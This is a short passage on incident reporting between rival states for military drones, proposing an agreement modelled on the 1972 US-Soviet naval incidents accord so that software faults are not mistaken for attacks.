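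Incident reporting between rival states would have to start with incidents that are already hard to hide. A state is unlikely to volunteer that its targeting software killed civilians, because the report would expose both a weakness and a possible crime. But if its drone strays across a border and the neighbour's radar tracks it, the state gains by quickly explaining that the drone malfunctioned. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union made a comparable agreement on dangerous encounters between their navies, with regular meetings to discuss incidents. A similar agreement for drones would reveal little about whether either side tests them well, but it could stop a software fault from being mistaken for an attack.
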